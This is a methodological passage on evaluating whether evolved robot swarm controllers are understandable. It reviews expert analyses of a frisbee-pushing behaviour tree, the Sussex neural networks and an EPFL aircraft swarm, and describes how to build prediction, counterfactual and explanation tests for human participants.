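"East" is an arrow of length 1 that points east, as seen from the robot. Its forward part is 1 when the robot faces east and −1 when it faces west. "Blue" points towards anything blue in view and is zero if nothing blue is in view. "Obstacle" points towards whatever the infrared sensors detect.

B2 is easy to describe. With nothing blue in view, the robot drives in an anticlockwise circle. When the frisbee appears at the edge of the camera's view, the blue term outweighs the other term and the robot turns towards the frisbee until it is straight ahead, at which point B1 takes over.

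B1 is harder to interpret, and Jones and colleagues write that its meaning "is not immediately clear". They first compared the sizes of its terms. The obstacle term never exceeds about 2 and the blue term never exceeds 0.32, so the two terms containing "east" largely determine the result, and B1 amounts to steering by compass. The blue term is in fact always zero, because B1 runs only when the blue object is straight ahead. Jones points this out for another tree with the same check. Even the nine-node tree therefore contains arithmetic that has no effect.

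If the robot faces west, the forward part is 20.7 and the leftward part is zero, so it drives straight ahead and pushes the frisbee west. If it faces east, the forward part is −20.7, and Jones and colleagues explain that the robot then stays where it is. So only robots on the correct side of the frisbee push it.

B1 makes a small error in heading worse. Suppose the robot faces about 6° to the right of west. The forward part is 20.6 and the leftward part is −0.65, which means slightly to the right, so the robot turns further away from west. The further it turns, the larger the sideways part becomes.

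Jones and colleagues reasoned that B2 could correct this. As the robot veers right, the frisbee leaves the centre of its view, B2 turns the robot back to the left, and B1 resumes, so the frisbee would move west on average. But when they simulated a single robot from this position, it did not reliably turn back far enough. After switching rapidly between the two rules, it settled into B2 and pushed the frisbee round in a circle. A lone robot with this tree has an average fitness of only 0.039.

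With two robots side by side behind the frisbee, the pushing became stable. The frisbee's path wavered but never turned into a circle. Jones and colleagues worked out why by inspecting the simulated tracks. When the frisbee drifts north, the robot on the north side spends more time in B2, which turns the group back. The robot on the south side does the same when the frisbee drifts south. Collision avoidance keeps the two robots apart. This would be hard to foresee from the tree, since only collision avoidance and one small term in B1 respond to other robots.

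People could therefore read the tree, but they still needed a simulator to predict a single robot's path correctly and to discover what two robots do together.

### How they tested the explanation

Because two robots placed neatly behind a frisbee might push it west by luck, Jones and colleagues scattered two robots around the frisbee at random, with random headings, and simulated eight seconds. They ran 100,000 simulations each with the evolved tree and a simple tree that only drives forward and avoids collisions. The simple tree's results clustered around zero. The evolved tree's median fitness stayed positive but fell gradually as the robots started further away, as one would expect if they have to find the frisbee before they can push it.

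This is good evidence that the tree makes robots seek out the frisbee and push it west. It is weaker evidence of *how* two robots keep the frisbee on course, because any tree that did so by another mechanism would produce similar scores. Jones describes a more specific test, in which two robots start behind the frisbee but face south. Robots with the simple tree pushed it south in a fairly straight line, while robots with the evolved tree steered it round to the west. This supports the idea that the robots actively correct the frisbee's course, though he illustrates it with only one starting position. A direct test would record over many simulations whether the north-side robot switches to B2 more often when the frisbee drifts north.

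Jones and colleagues also simulated groups of up to 16 robots. Fitness rose more than proportionally with group size up to seven robots, then levelled off at about 0.3. They take the rapid growth as evidence of cooperation, but it may partly reflect how badly a lone robot performs, since any useful pair looks good by comparison. A second tree from the same run, which Jones analysed in the thesis, works better on a lone robot and shows no such growth.

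As a last step, Jones and colleagues used what they had learned to improve the tree. Since a lone robot could not push reliably, they adjusted four numbers by hand to make it more stable:

| What the number controls | Evolved value | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| B1: sideways steering | 6.55 | 2 |
| B1: forward drive | −20.7 | −48 |
| B2: direction of the search circle | 39° | 70.3° |
| B2: pull towards anything blue | 12.3 | 48 |

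In 1,000 simulations of each version, average fitness rose from 0.27 to 0.30, about 10 per cent, and a lone robot's fitness rose from 0.039 to 0.12. The changes in the controller fit the explanation. Relative to the forward drive, the sideways part of B1, which turns the robot away from west, became almost eight times weaker, and B2's pull back towards the frisbee became about four times stronger.

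Still, someone who did not understand the tree, or a computer searching over the four numbers, could have found similar values by trial and error. The improvement would be stronger evidence of understanding if the researchers had first written down which way to change each number and what they expected to happen. Jones reports in the thesis that, as a side effect, the tuned version lost the faster-than-proportional growth in larger groups.

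### When the text of the tree is not enough

The other two robots ran the second tree mentioned above. Explaining it required knowledge of the interpreter, the software that executes the trees. The interpreter allows a tree to set the target only once per update. At the start of each update, it gives the target the special value "not a number", and it treats the target as unset while it has that value. One node in the second tree reads the target before it has been set, calculates with "not a number" and writes the result back. The result is also "not a number", so the target still counts as unset and a later node can set it. As a result, when the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot alternates between two commands from one update to the next.

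A person who knew the notation perfectly would expect the interpreter to block the later node. Jones found the explanation because he knew how the interpreter stored the target. He also reports a software error that made the conditions "blue on the left" and "blue on the right" fail every time. The simplification rules treat both as ordinary checks, so the program would leave them in a tree, where their names would mislead readers. Researchers planning a study should test each named condition and action separately, and either fix such faults before evolution starts or tell participants about them.

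### Explaining evolved neural networks at Sussex

If experts could explain only trees and other readable controllers, their explanations would be evidence in favour of those notations. But experts have also explained evolved neural networks. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, worked at the University of Sussex with a simulated robot that had two light sensors and six touch sensors. It moved in a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The fitness rewarded time spent near the centre:

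fitness = sum over time of exp(−s × distance from the centre²)

The constant s is large enough that a robot near the wall scores almost nothing. Cliff and colleagues evolved eight separate populations and analysed the best network from each of the two highest-scoring ones. Both robots drove to the centre and stayed there. The networks had 15 and 16 units, with connections running in all directions, and the researchers admit that the diagram of the 15-unit network doesn't make clear how it works.

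They first removed units that could not affect anything, such as one with no outgoing connections. Next they recorded the activity of every unit while the robot drove to the centre, and set aside the ones that stayed inactive or served only the touch sensors. Random noise inside the network still obscured the pattern, so they switched the noise off and recorded again. Finally they redrew the diagram according to what each unit did, ignoring the original division into input, hidden and output units.

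In the redrawn 15-unit network, unit 2 switches the robot between driving in a curve and spinning on the spot. While plenty of light reaches the sensors, unit 2 is active and blocks unit 12, and the robot drives in a curve. At the centre, the sensors take in more of the dark wall, so less light reaches them. Unit 2 then switches off, unit 12 becomes active, and the robot spins. Unit 2 was originally the input for a touch sensor, so a reader who trusted its label would have looked for the switch in the wrong place.

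The 16-unit network, by contrast, uses only one of its two light sensors, and the robot drives straight to the centre except for brief, tight turns. For this network, Cliff and colleagues added a step, using weighted connections to replace units that only pass on a signal.

Cliff and colleagues' explanation of the 15-unit network appears to cover everything the robot does without internal noise. With noise, unit 13 can switch on or off at random, so the robot may change its direction of turn several times on the way to the centre. The explanation still holds for the switch from approaching to spinning, but nobody could use it to predict the exact path. It also leaves out what happens when the robot touches a wall, and it depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the arena. They did not try the most direct test, disabling unit 2 to see whether the robot starts spinning in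 the wrong place.

Jones's reduced trees can replace the originals in the robot, but the redrawn networks leave out units and noise that can affect the robot in other situations, so they are closer to explanations than to controllers. Researchers could show people a redrawn network in a study, but they would first have to run it and measure how much its behaviour differs from the original's.

The Sussex group's *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993) continued in this direction, combining qualitative and quantitative analysis to understand similar networks.

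### Rebuilding an evolved swarm by hand at EPFL

*Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots* (Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano, 2009) explains an evolved network without tracing its units. The network steers each aircraft in a simulated swarm of 20 small fixed-wing planes. The planes take off one after another from a base and must find a person on the ground up to 550 metres away. They then relay radio messages between that person and the base, although each radio reaches only about 100 metres. The network has three inputs: the plane's heading, the number of relays between it and the base, and the number between it and the person. Four hidden units connect these inputs to a single output, the rate of turn.

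The best swarms formed a chain northwards from the base, swept it from west to east until it reached the person, and then circled on the spot to keep the connection. To find out how, Hauert and colleagues plotted an aircraft's path for different numbers of relays to the base. They concluded that every aircraft turns in the same direction and drifts by turning more tightly on some headings than on others. An aircraft drifts away from the base while it is connected and back towards the base when it loses the connection. Its average turn rate differs between the two cases, so repeatedly losing and regaining the connection moves the chain sideways, producing a sweep that no single aircraft performs.

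Hauert and colleagues then wrote a controller based on these observations. An aircraft connected to both the base and the person circles as tightly as it can. One connected only to the base drifts north, alternating between turns of radius r₁ and r₂. Any other aircraft drifts south, alternating between r₃ and r₄. Because these paths have a simple geometry, a formula can predict how large an area the swarm will search. The researchers used it to choose the four radii for five areas and ran 100 simulated deployments for each. The swarms covered the intended areas. In an area of 500 by 500 metres, the swarm found every person and kept the connection, with interruptions, until the end of each trial.

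Predicting the effect of a new setting goes further than the hand-tuning of the frisbee tree, but the prediction concerns the hand-written controller. Hauert and colleagues say they deliberately did not copy the evolved solution exactly. Their chain sweeps in parallel, while the evolved one swings around the base, and they tested it with a row of radio beacons instead of a single base. Their success shows that the ideas they took from the evolved swarm are enough to build one that works. It doesn't establish that those ideas describe the evolved network correctly in every situation, and there are no matching logs to check this. Hauert (2010), in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Communication-Based Aerial Swarms*, later extended the behaviours found in this way to flight in wind.

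### What an expert's explanation is evidence of

Each of these teams came to understand at least one evolved controller well enough to explain most of what it does, so evolved controllers are not all beyond human understanding. These successes provide little evidence about which notation is easier to understand, because they include neural networks as well as a tree. To show that trees are easier, researchers would have to compare how long experts need to understand each kind of controller and how accurate their explanations are. None of the teams reports how long its analysis took.

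We also don't know whether someone without the analysts' background, such as an engineer at another company, would have reached the same explanations. The analysts had built the simulators and designed the experiments, and Jones had also written the interpreter. They could run as many simulations as they liked and correct their explanations when the robot did something unexpected, as happened with the lone robot and the frisbee.

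Researchers could learn more from such analyses with little extra work. They could record the hours they spend and write down each prediction before running the simulation that tests it. They could also give the same controller and simulator to an analyst from outside the project and compare the two explanations.

Expert analysis also helps in preparing a study, because it identifies situations in which a controller does something surprising. The frisbee tree suits prediction questions because it has several such situations and is small enough for participants to learn. But the correct answers should come from running the controller. If the answer key had been based on the first reading of B1 and B2, anyone who correctly predicted that a lone robot ends up pushing the frisbee in circles would have been marked wrong.

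## Asking people to predict what the robot will do

In a prediction test, the researcher describes a situation and people predict what the robot will do in it. The researcher can check their answers by running the controller in the same situation, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of how clear the controller is. People who do well on situations they have not seen before can predict the robot's behaviour, which is half of what "understandable" means, but they may not be able to explain it.

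A limited search found no study that scored people on how well they predicted what a robot with an evolved controller would do. The closest studies used learned policies and planners. Those studies are more useful as examples of how to design a test than as evidence about evolved controllers.

### Three questions about the frisbee tree

The tree that Jones and colleagues evolved for pushing a frisbee west makes a good worked example, because they published what it does in several specific situations. Unless the robot sees something blue straight ahead, it follows rule B2:

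target = arrow of length 1 pointing 39° to the left + 12.3 × direction to blue

With nothing blue in view, the second term is zero and the robot heads 39° to the left. If the frisbee is visible only in the right third of the camera image, the direction to blue is an arrow pointing 18.7° to the right. This arrow appears to have length 1, since the paper gives 0.32 as its largest sideways part and 0.32 is the sine of 18.7°. Each arrow has a forward part and a leftward part:

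| | Forward | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in left turn | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 12.3 × direction to blue | 11.65 | −3.94 |
| Target | 12.43 | −3.31 |

The leftward part is negative, so the robot heads right, at the angle whose tangent is 3.31 ÷ 12.43, which is about 15°. This heading is a little to the left of the frisbee because the built-in turn still has a small effect. The camera image yields only five possible directions to blue, so the same calculation gives every heading B2 can produce: 39° left with no blue in view, 20° or 12° left when the frisbee is on the left, and 6° or 15° right when it is on the right.

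A question about the next command might be:

> The frisbee is visible only in the right third of the camera image, and nothing else is close to the robot. Which way does the robot head next?
>
> - (a) 39° to the left
> - (b) 20° to the left
> - (c) Straight ahead
> - (d) 15° to the right

The answer is (d). Someone who ignores the blue term will choose (a). Someone who subtracts 18.7 from 39, or who confuses left and right, will choose (b). Someone who thinks any sight of the frisbee starts the push will choose (c). An option of 18.7° to the right would be unfair, because it describes almost the same movement as the correct answer and would mostly catch people who had not done the arithmetic.

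The second question is about the path of one robot, and its answer comes from a simulation that Jones and colleagues plotted:

> A lone robot is 30 centimetres east of the frisbee and faces east, so the frisbee is behind it. What does it do over the next three seconds?
>
> - (a) It drives in a straight line, 39° to the left of where it was facing.
> - (b) It curves round to the left until it sees the frisbee, then heads for it.
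> - (c) It turns on the spot until it faces the frisbee, then drives to it.
> - (d) It drives straight ahead until it reaches the wall.

The answer is (b). The third question, which also has a published simulation behind it, is about two robots:

> Two robots are just east of the frisbee, side by side and 10 centimetres apart, and both face west. What happens to the frisbee?
>
> - (a) It moves west along a wavering path.
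> - (b) It veers off to the north or south until it reaches a wall.
> - (c) It goes round in a circle.
> - (d) It hardly moves, because the robots keep turning away from each other.

The answer is (a). A participant who calculates every command correctly can still get both of these questions wrong. In the path question, the robot sets a new target ten times a second, each 39° to the left of its current heading, so it keeps turning and travels in a circle. A participant who treats the 39° as a fixed direction chooses the straight line.

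For the question about two robots, the same participant applies the other rule, B1, to one of them. They notice that a small error in its heading grows and conclude that the frisbee veers off. Their calculation is correct for the first moments, but it leaves out what happens once the frisbee is no longer in the centre of the robot's view, as well as the other robot. A participant who follows a lone robot further might choose (c), because a lone robot can end up there.

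### Choosing the situations

Many robots spend most of their time doing one or two things, so a test built from random moments in a simulation mostly covers those. Den Toom's three-state machines, for example, spent 99 per cent of their time in one state. A test of 30 random moments from such a controller would include, on average, less than one moment in any other state.

A better method is to run the controller from several hundred random starting positions, log which rule or branch is in use at every update, and sort the moments into three groups:

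- **Common:** the robot is using one of its main rules and will continue to do so.
- **Rare:** it is using a rule or branch that accounts for only a few per cent of the time.
- **Near a switch:** it will change from one rule to another within the next second or so.

The researcher then draws the same number of situations from each group. Situations near a switch are difficult because a small change in what the robot senses can have a large effect. Suppose the frisbee robot faces south-west and the frisbee is slightly to the right of the centre of its view. B2 sends the robot 6° to the right. If the frisbee were exactly in the centre, B1 would steer by compass and send the robot 17° to the left.

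A study should report results for the three groups separately, because the overall score depends on how many situations of each kind the test includes. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time in common situations, 50 per cent near a switch and 40 per cent in rare ones. They will score 60 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. If the robot spends 90 per cent of its time in common situations, 6 per cent near a switch and 4 per cent in rare ones, the same people would be right about 86 per cent of the time while watching it work. That might satisfy an operator, but an engineer looking for faults would be more concerned about the 40 per cent in rare situations.

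Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) faced a similar sampling problem in *GANterfactual-RL* when they collected game states from trained Pac-Man agents. Consecutive states looked much alike, and the agents were likely to revisit states and chose some actions far more often than others. The researchers replaced the agent's choice with a random action 20 per cent of the time, which took the game into more varied states, and kept only the agent's own choices as data. They then deleted duplicates and kept an equal number of states for each action. Researchers testing a robot controller could likewise nudge the simulated robot off course occasionally, but they should not count a situation as common if the robot reaches it only when nudged.

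The situations in the test must not appear in the training material, so the researcher should assign each simulation entirely to training or entirely to the test. Two moments half a second apart in the same simulation are nearly the same situation, and a participant who has seen one of them in a video can answer a question about the other from memory.

Mirror-image situations are particularly useful tests for the frisbee tree. If a training video shows the robot turning left to find a frisbee on its left, some participants will conclude that it takes the shorter way round. They will then predict a right turn when the frisbee is out of view on the right, but B2 turns the robot left in both cases.

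### Getting the right answer and writing the wrong ones

The simulation that provides the answer has to start from the exact state the question describes, including the robot's heading, its neighbours and anything in its memory, such as a kilobot's position in its tree. The researcher should also define the outcomes before running it, for example by deciding that "moves west" means moving at least 20 centimetres west. Otherwise, they may be tempted to interpret an ambiguous path to fit one of the options.

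The simulator may be wrong about the real robot. Jones and colleagues recorded one or two real robots pushing the frisbee, recreated the same scenes in simulation and adjusted friction and collisions until the paths were as close as possible. They also measured the random variation in the robots' movements and simulated ten times as much, to mask the simulator's remaining errors. The real swarms still moved the frisbee less than half as fast, on average, as the simulated ones. Simulated answers about direction are therefore probably more reliable than those about distance. If the claim is about real robots, researchers need to check at least a sample of the answers on real robots.

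The most informative wrong options are answers that people reach by misreading the controller. Researchers can collect them by giving a few people the questions without options and noting the most common mistakes. Whatever misled the experts at first is also likely to mislead participants. Each wrong option should describe something the robot does in another situation, because participants can rule out absurd options without knowing anything about the controller. For example, turning on the spot is a fair option in the path question because the robots do this to avoid collisions.

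Options written this way also make wrong answers useful. If half the participants choose the straight line in the path question, the researchers know that those people are applying the command once instead of repeatedly. They can explain this point better in the training or report it as a weakness of the notation.

### Controllers that behave randomly

The same situation can lead to different outcomes because motors and sensors are noisy, other robots move unpredictably, and some controllers make random choices. For example, the notation used by Jones and colleagues includes checks that succeed with a given probability.

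The researcher should run each situation, say, 200 times and use the most common outcome as the correct answer. The question should ask what the robot will *most likely* do. If the answer key came from a single run, and the most common outcome occurs in 70 per cent of runs, someone who knows the controller perfectly would still lose the mark 30 per cent of the time.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used three forms of question that suit random behaviour: whether certain robots *can* complete a task, which robots are *most likely* to complete it, and whether one task *must* always come before another. One successful simulation run proves that the robots can complete the task, and a few hundred runs show which robots are most likely to. But no number of runs can prove that something must always happen. For example, an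 exception that occurs in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Answering a "must" question therefore requires an argument from the structure of the controller, such as showing that a check always comes before an action.

Sometimes no outcome is clearly the most likely. Jones and colleagues report that when a lone robot pushes the frisbee, the frisbee sometimes goes round in a circle and sometimes takes an erratic path west, depending on the exact starting position. In such cases, the researcher can ask people how many out of ten attempts from roughly this position end with the frisbee going in a circle.

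Leaving such situations out, though simpler, would make the controller look more predictable than it is, because many of them lie near a switch between rules. Researchers who drop them should report how many of the sampled situations they dropped.

### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question asks how the behaviour would differ if one thing in the situation or the controller were changed. Huber and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man agent that does not take the fastest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognized that path as the fastest. Either explanation fits what the agent does, so a person with the wrong one can still predict the move correctly. Asking what the agent would do if the ghost were removed can reveal the mistake, because the two explanations then lead to different predictions.

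The frisbee tree offers several questions of this kind. Participants already know that the robot heads 15° to the right when the frisbee is in the right third of the image:

> If the frisbee were in the left third instead, would the robot turn left by the same amount, by more or by less?

The answer is more, about 20°, because the built-in left turn now adds to the pull towards the frisbee. Another question changes the controller:

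> The frisbee is in the right third of the image. If the number 12.3 were changed to 1, would the robot still turn towards the frisbee?

The robot would head about 10° to the left, because the built-in turn would outweigh the pull. Any number below about 2 has this effect. Someone who has learned only that "the robot turns towards the frisbee" will get this wrong, even if they answer every ordinary question about B2 correctly.

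Counterfactual questions can also be about the group. Participants see two robots pushing the frisbee west, and the researcher asks what would happen if one were taken away. The remaining robot can't reliably keep the frisbee on course, but anyone who thinks that each robot pushes west on its own will say that the frisbee continues west, perhaps more slowly. This question tests whether people know that the steady push depends on both robots, which they don't need to know to answer the original question about two robots.

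The researcher has to run both the original situation and the changed one, and state what stays the same, because changing one thing often changes another. For example, if the robot faces south instead of west, the frisbee also moves in its camera image, unless the researcher moves the frisbee too.

Counterfactual explanations, unlike counterfactual questions, show people the changed situation and tell them what the agent would do. Huber and colleagues tested such explanations on people recruited online. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one mainly pursued blue ghosts, another pursued power pills and the third avoided ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five game states and the action it chose in each, and had to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They could earn one point per agent.

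The 30 people without explanations averaged 0.8 points out of 3. The 23 who also saw altered game states from the researchers' new method averaged 1.65, and the 28 who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18. This suggests that comparing a situation with an altered version helps people see what an agent responds to. However, the groups may not be fully comparable. Each began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the new method's group but nobody from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images. People without explanations could not be excluded for this, so their group may have kept more inattentive participants.

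The altered images were also unreliable. In a separate check, only 46 to 59 per cent of the images from the new method made the Pac-Man agents choose the intended action. Researchers working with a robot simulator can avoid this problem by moving the frisbee and running the controller again.

Neither type of explanation helped people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game, since people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. A robot test may have the same problem. People can know what a controller responds to and still misjudge the result because they don't know how a frisbee moves when a robot pushes it off centre.

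### How well people have predicted learned policies

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is a small study that illustrates several of these design problems. The researchers trained neural networks to steer a simulated car along a lane using camera images, then used decision trees to translate the activity of individual neurons into conditions about the car, such as its distance from the centre of the lane.

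Ten people saw the camera image and these conditions, and could choose between the network's actual steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction, or decline to choose. They were right 60.3 per cent of the time for most types of network and 64.8 per cent for a sparsely connected type. The questionnaire had 144 questions and took about 20 minutes, or roughly eight seconds per question. The paper accounts for only 124 of the questions, 62 for each category.

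Since guessing would give 50 per cent, Wang and colleagues conclude that the conditions help people understand the robot's decisions. But the camera image shows the road, so anyone who knows that the car should stay in its lane can try to work out which way it should steer. Without a group that saw only the image, we can't tell whether the conditions helped people, made no difference or distracted them.

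In the driving task, on average only 52 to 62 per cent of the conditions inferred from a network's neurons were true of the car's actual position and movement. Low scores may therefore reflect the quality of the translation more than the participants' understanding. Every question was about a single steering angle, so even a perfect score would have shown only readability.

The two studies by Boggess and colleagues used groups of agents that learned to carry out tasks together, such as rescuing victims and fighting fires, in simulated grid worlds. Each agent acted on what it could sense nearby. In the first study, 20 people each answered six questions with one kind of summary and six with another. One kind showed a separate diagram for each agent, with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The other listed which agents did which tasks, the rules about the order of tasks and the three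 most frequent plans for the whole group.

Participants got an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions right with the group summary and 3.1 with the separate diagrams. Some questions, such as whether one task must always come before another, have yes-or-no answers, so 3.1 may not be far above guessing. Boggess and colleagues point out that the separate diagrams can mislead, because each agent's most likely sequence may not be part of the group's most likely plan. The frisbee robots have the same problem, since someone who knows what one robot does alone may be wrong about what two do together. Participants could find the answers in the summaries, so this study measured how well they read a summary, not whether they could predict what the agents would do in a new situation.

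The second study comes closer to a prediction test. Twenty-one people saw a map of a rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks, along with a written explanation. For one type of question, they saw a map in which the agents had not completed a task, read an explanation of why, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. This is a good design because people had to apply what they had learned to a new case.

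People again answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with the older kind, on all three types of question. The improvements were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, probably in part because the older explanations lacked some of the information needed. The new ones separated what *must* happen from what *may* happen, while the older ones listed only certainties. If the right answer was that a task "may" be necessary, people with the older explanations had little chance of finding it. Researchers studying evolved controllers can reduce this problem by writing the questions before they prepare the material for each group, and by taking the answers from simulations instead of from either explanation.

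The participants in both studies were students or other people recruited through university mailing lists, and their average age was in the early twenties. The studies show that people can answer questions about random group behaviour after a short tutorial, but not how well people would do with the text of an evolved controller.

Participants can also show their predictions by acting on them. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), people used a smartphone to steer a small robot while an autonomous robot visited five power sources and switched them off. To do well, they had to anticipate the order the autonomous robot would follow and adapt to it. The autonomous robot used two different planners, and the researchers used an earlier online test to help choose the layouts. People had predicted one planner better in some layouts, the other better in others, and both about equally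 well in the rest. A similar balance would be useful when comparing two controllers, because situations that happen to suit one of them could determine the result. Acting on a prediction is closer to an operator's work than choosing from a list, but a bad result may reflect clumsy steering instead of a wrong prediction.

### When people predict from the robot's goal

The main objection to prediction tests is that people may work out the answer from the robot's evident goal without understanding its controller. In the question about two robots, for example, a participant who has never seen the tree but knows that the robots are supposed to push the frisbee west will probably choose the right answer. The same participant is also likely to say that a robot with the frisbee on its right will turn right. This strategy will succeed more often when the controller does its job well.

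Correct predictions based on the robot's goal are enough to show that operators can predict the robot, but they don't show that people understand the controller or that its notation helps them. Even for operators, though, predictions matter most when the robot is about to do something it shouldn't, which is when predictions based on the goal are wrong.

Researchers can respond by including situations in which the controller fails or acts against its goal. The frisbee tree provides at least three:

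| Situation | Prediction from the goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is west of the frisbee and faces it | Drives round to the other side | Stays where it is |
| The frisbee is to the robot's right, out of view | Turns right | Curves left |
| A lone robot is pushing the frisbee and faces slightly to the right of west | Corrects its course and pushes the frisbee west | Ends up pushing the frisbee in a circle |

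In the first situation, the robot faces east, so under B1 it stays where it is. If it turns slightly away from east, B1 turns it back. A researcher would need to confirm this in the simulator before using the question. Someone predicting from the robot's goal has no reason to expect it to stand still in front of the object it is supposed to move.

If the test included only such situations, participants might notice that the sensible answer is always wrong and start choosing the strangest option. The test should therefore also include ordinary situations, and participants should not learn until the end how many there are of each kind or whether their answers were right.

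People who have only a description of the robot and its task can also help researchers choose the questions. The most useful questions for testing understanding are those that this group usually gets wrong but that people can answer by working through the controller. Questions that most of the group answers correctly may still belong in a test of everyday prediction. Researchers should select the questions with one group and use a different group for the comparison in the study. Some questions will have been selected only because the first group happened to guess badly, so reusing that group would make its score misleadingly low.

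If a controller almost always succeeds, researchers may have few failures to ask about. They can instead ask about details that the goal doesn't determine, such as which way the robot turns when both ways are equally good, how close it comes to an obstacle before it reacts, or what it does after losing sight of its target. For instance, someone who knows only that the robot has to find a frisbee can't infer that it will search by circling anticlockwise.

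## Asking people to explain the controller and to change it

A participant who correctly predicts that the frisbee robot will turn left may have worked it out from the tree, or may just think that robots like this always turn left. Asking for an explanation can reveal which, and the working definition of "understandable" requires people to explain behaviour as well as predict it. Explanations are harder to mark than predictions, because two people can describe the same behaviour in very different words. Researchers can also ask people to change the controller, which is easier to check because they can run the edited version and see what the robot does.

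### Marking a free explanation

The researcher starts with a reference list of short facts about the controller and checks each one in simulation. A list for the frisbee tree might be:

1. With nothing blue in view, the robot drives in an anticlockwise circle.
2. When the frisbee is at the edge of its view, the robot turns towards it.
3. When the frisbee is straight ahead and the robot faces west, it drives forward and pushes.
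4. When the frisbee is straight ahead and the robot faces east, it stays where it is.
5. A lone robot can't reliably keep the frisbee moving west, but two side by side can.
6. Avoiding collisions takes priority over everything else.

Suppose a participant writes this (invented) answer:

> The robots drive in circles to the left until they see the frisbee, then turn towards it. If a robot is on the wrong side, it goes round to the other side. Then it pushes the frisbee west. One robot could do the job alone, but it would take longer.

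| What the participant wrote | Fact | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The robots search in circles to the left | 1 | Correct |
| They turn towards the frisbee | 2 | Correct |
| A robot on the wrong side goes round | 4 | False |
| It pushes the frisbee west | 3 | Correct |
| One robot could do the job alone | 5 | False |
| Nothing about collisions | 6 | Missing |

The participant has three facts right, two wrong and one missing. Researchers should report these numbers separately. If they subtracted false statements from correct ones, this participant would score 1, the same as someone who wrote only that the robots search in circles. But the first participant would wait for a robot on the wrong side to drive round, and might remove one of two robots, believing the other could manage alone. For an operator, false beliefs like these are usually worse than missing facts.

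Some facts are easy to guess from the task, such as that the robots push the frisbee west, so researchers should check how often people with only a description of the task mention each fact. Participants may also write true statements that are not on the list. Researchers can test unlisted statements in the simulator, add the true ones to the list, and mark everyone's answers again.

Participants who can see the tree can also copy from it. An answer such as "If there is blue ahead, use the first rule" is correct but shows only that they can read the tree, so the facts on the list should describe behaviour over time. Researchers can also ask about a particular event, such as why a robot is standing still in front of the frisbee. A good answer connects the rule to the situation, for example by explaining that the robot faces east, so the compass part of the rule cancels its forward movement.

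### Using two raters

Two people should mark every answer independently, without knowing which group the participant was in. The wording may reveal the group, since someone who writes "selector" has probably read the tree. Researchers can ask participants to use everyday words, and someone who is not marking can replace any technical terms that remain.

The percentage of marks on which the raters agree can be misleading. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 answers contains fact 4, and they agree on 82. If each rater finds the fact in half of the answers, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

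kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each rater instead found the fact in only 10 of the 100 answers, they would agree on 82 by chance alone, mostly because both would say the fact was absent. The same 82 per cent agreement would then give a kappa of 0.

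Researchers should calculate kappa before the raters discuss their disagreements. A low value for one fact often means its wording is unclear. For example, one rater may accept "it gets stuck" for fact 4 while the other does not. Testing the list on a few practice answers exposes such problems early. After the real marking, the raters can settle any remaining disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide.

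### Showing people a robot's plan as it runs

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) asked people to explain what a small tracked robot was doing. The researchers wrote the robot's plan by hand, so their results are not about an evolved controller. The plan is a hierarchy similar to a behaviour tree, with six "drives" at the top in order of priority: Sleep, Protect Motors, Moving So Look, Detect Human, Emergency Avoid and Roam. The robot's job is to search for people. When it senses heat that might come from a person, it moves about and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to move, because movement keeps triggering its heat sensor.

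In the online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot in a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included a diagram of the plan that highlighted each drive as it became active, while the other 22 saw no diagram. The researchers had matched the two groups as closely as they could, mainly on gender and the number of programmers.

Afterwards, participants described the robot's task and explained why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group it came from. Wortham and colleagues then dropped the question about stopping because only one person had realized that it referred to Sleep, which left a maximum score of 6.

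The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Fifty-five adults watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large screen by the pen showed the live plan during some periods and was off during others. The researchers reworded the question about stopping to mention that the robot's lights go out, and six people answered it correctly. This time the question counted towards the score, so the maximum for the four questions should be 8, but the published table still gives 6.

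| Average score | Robot only | Robot and live plan |
|---|---|---|
| Online video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| In person | 1.89 | 3.52 |

If the plan made no difference, gaps this large would occur less than one time in a hundred. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) had earlier put the online difference at 0.53 standard deviations, but its averages and spread imply about 0.85. A similar study would need about two and a half times as many people to detect the smaller difference than the larger one.

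The groups in the science centre were less well matched than those online. Nine of the 27 people who saw the plan had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five of the 28 who did not see it. But the online experiment gave nearly the same result, so this difference in education is unlikely to fully explain the finding. Together, the experiments are good evidence that seeing a robot's plan as it runs can help people explain the robot better than watching it alone.

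The plan's labels probably account for part of the improvement. A participant who saw "Detect Human" light up could copy those words into the answer about the robot's task. This works only if the names are accurate, and the evolved "stop" behaviour made a robot spin. Researchers could repeat the experiment with an evolved tree, highlighting each branch as it runs, and show one group the original names and another group neutral labels such as "behaviour A".

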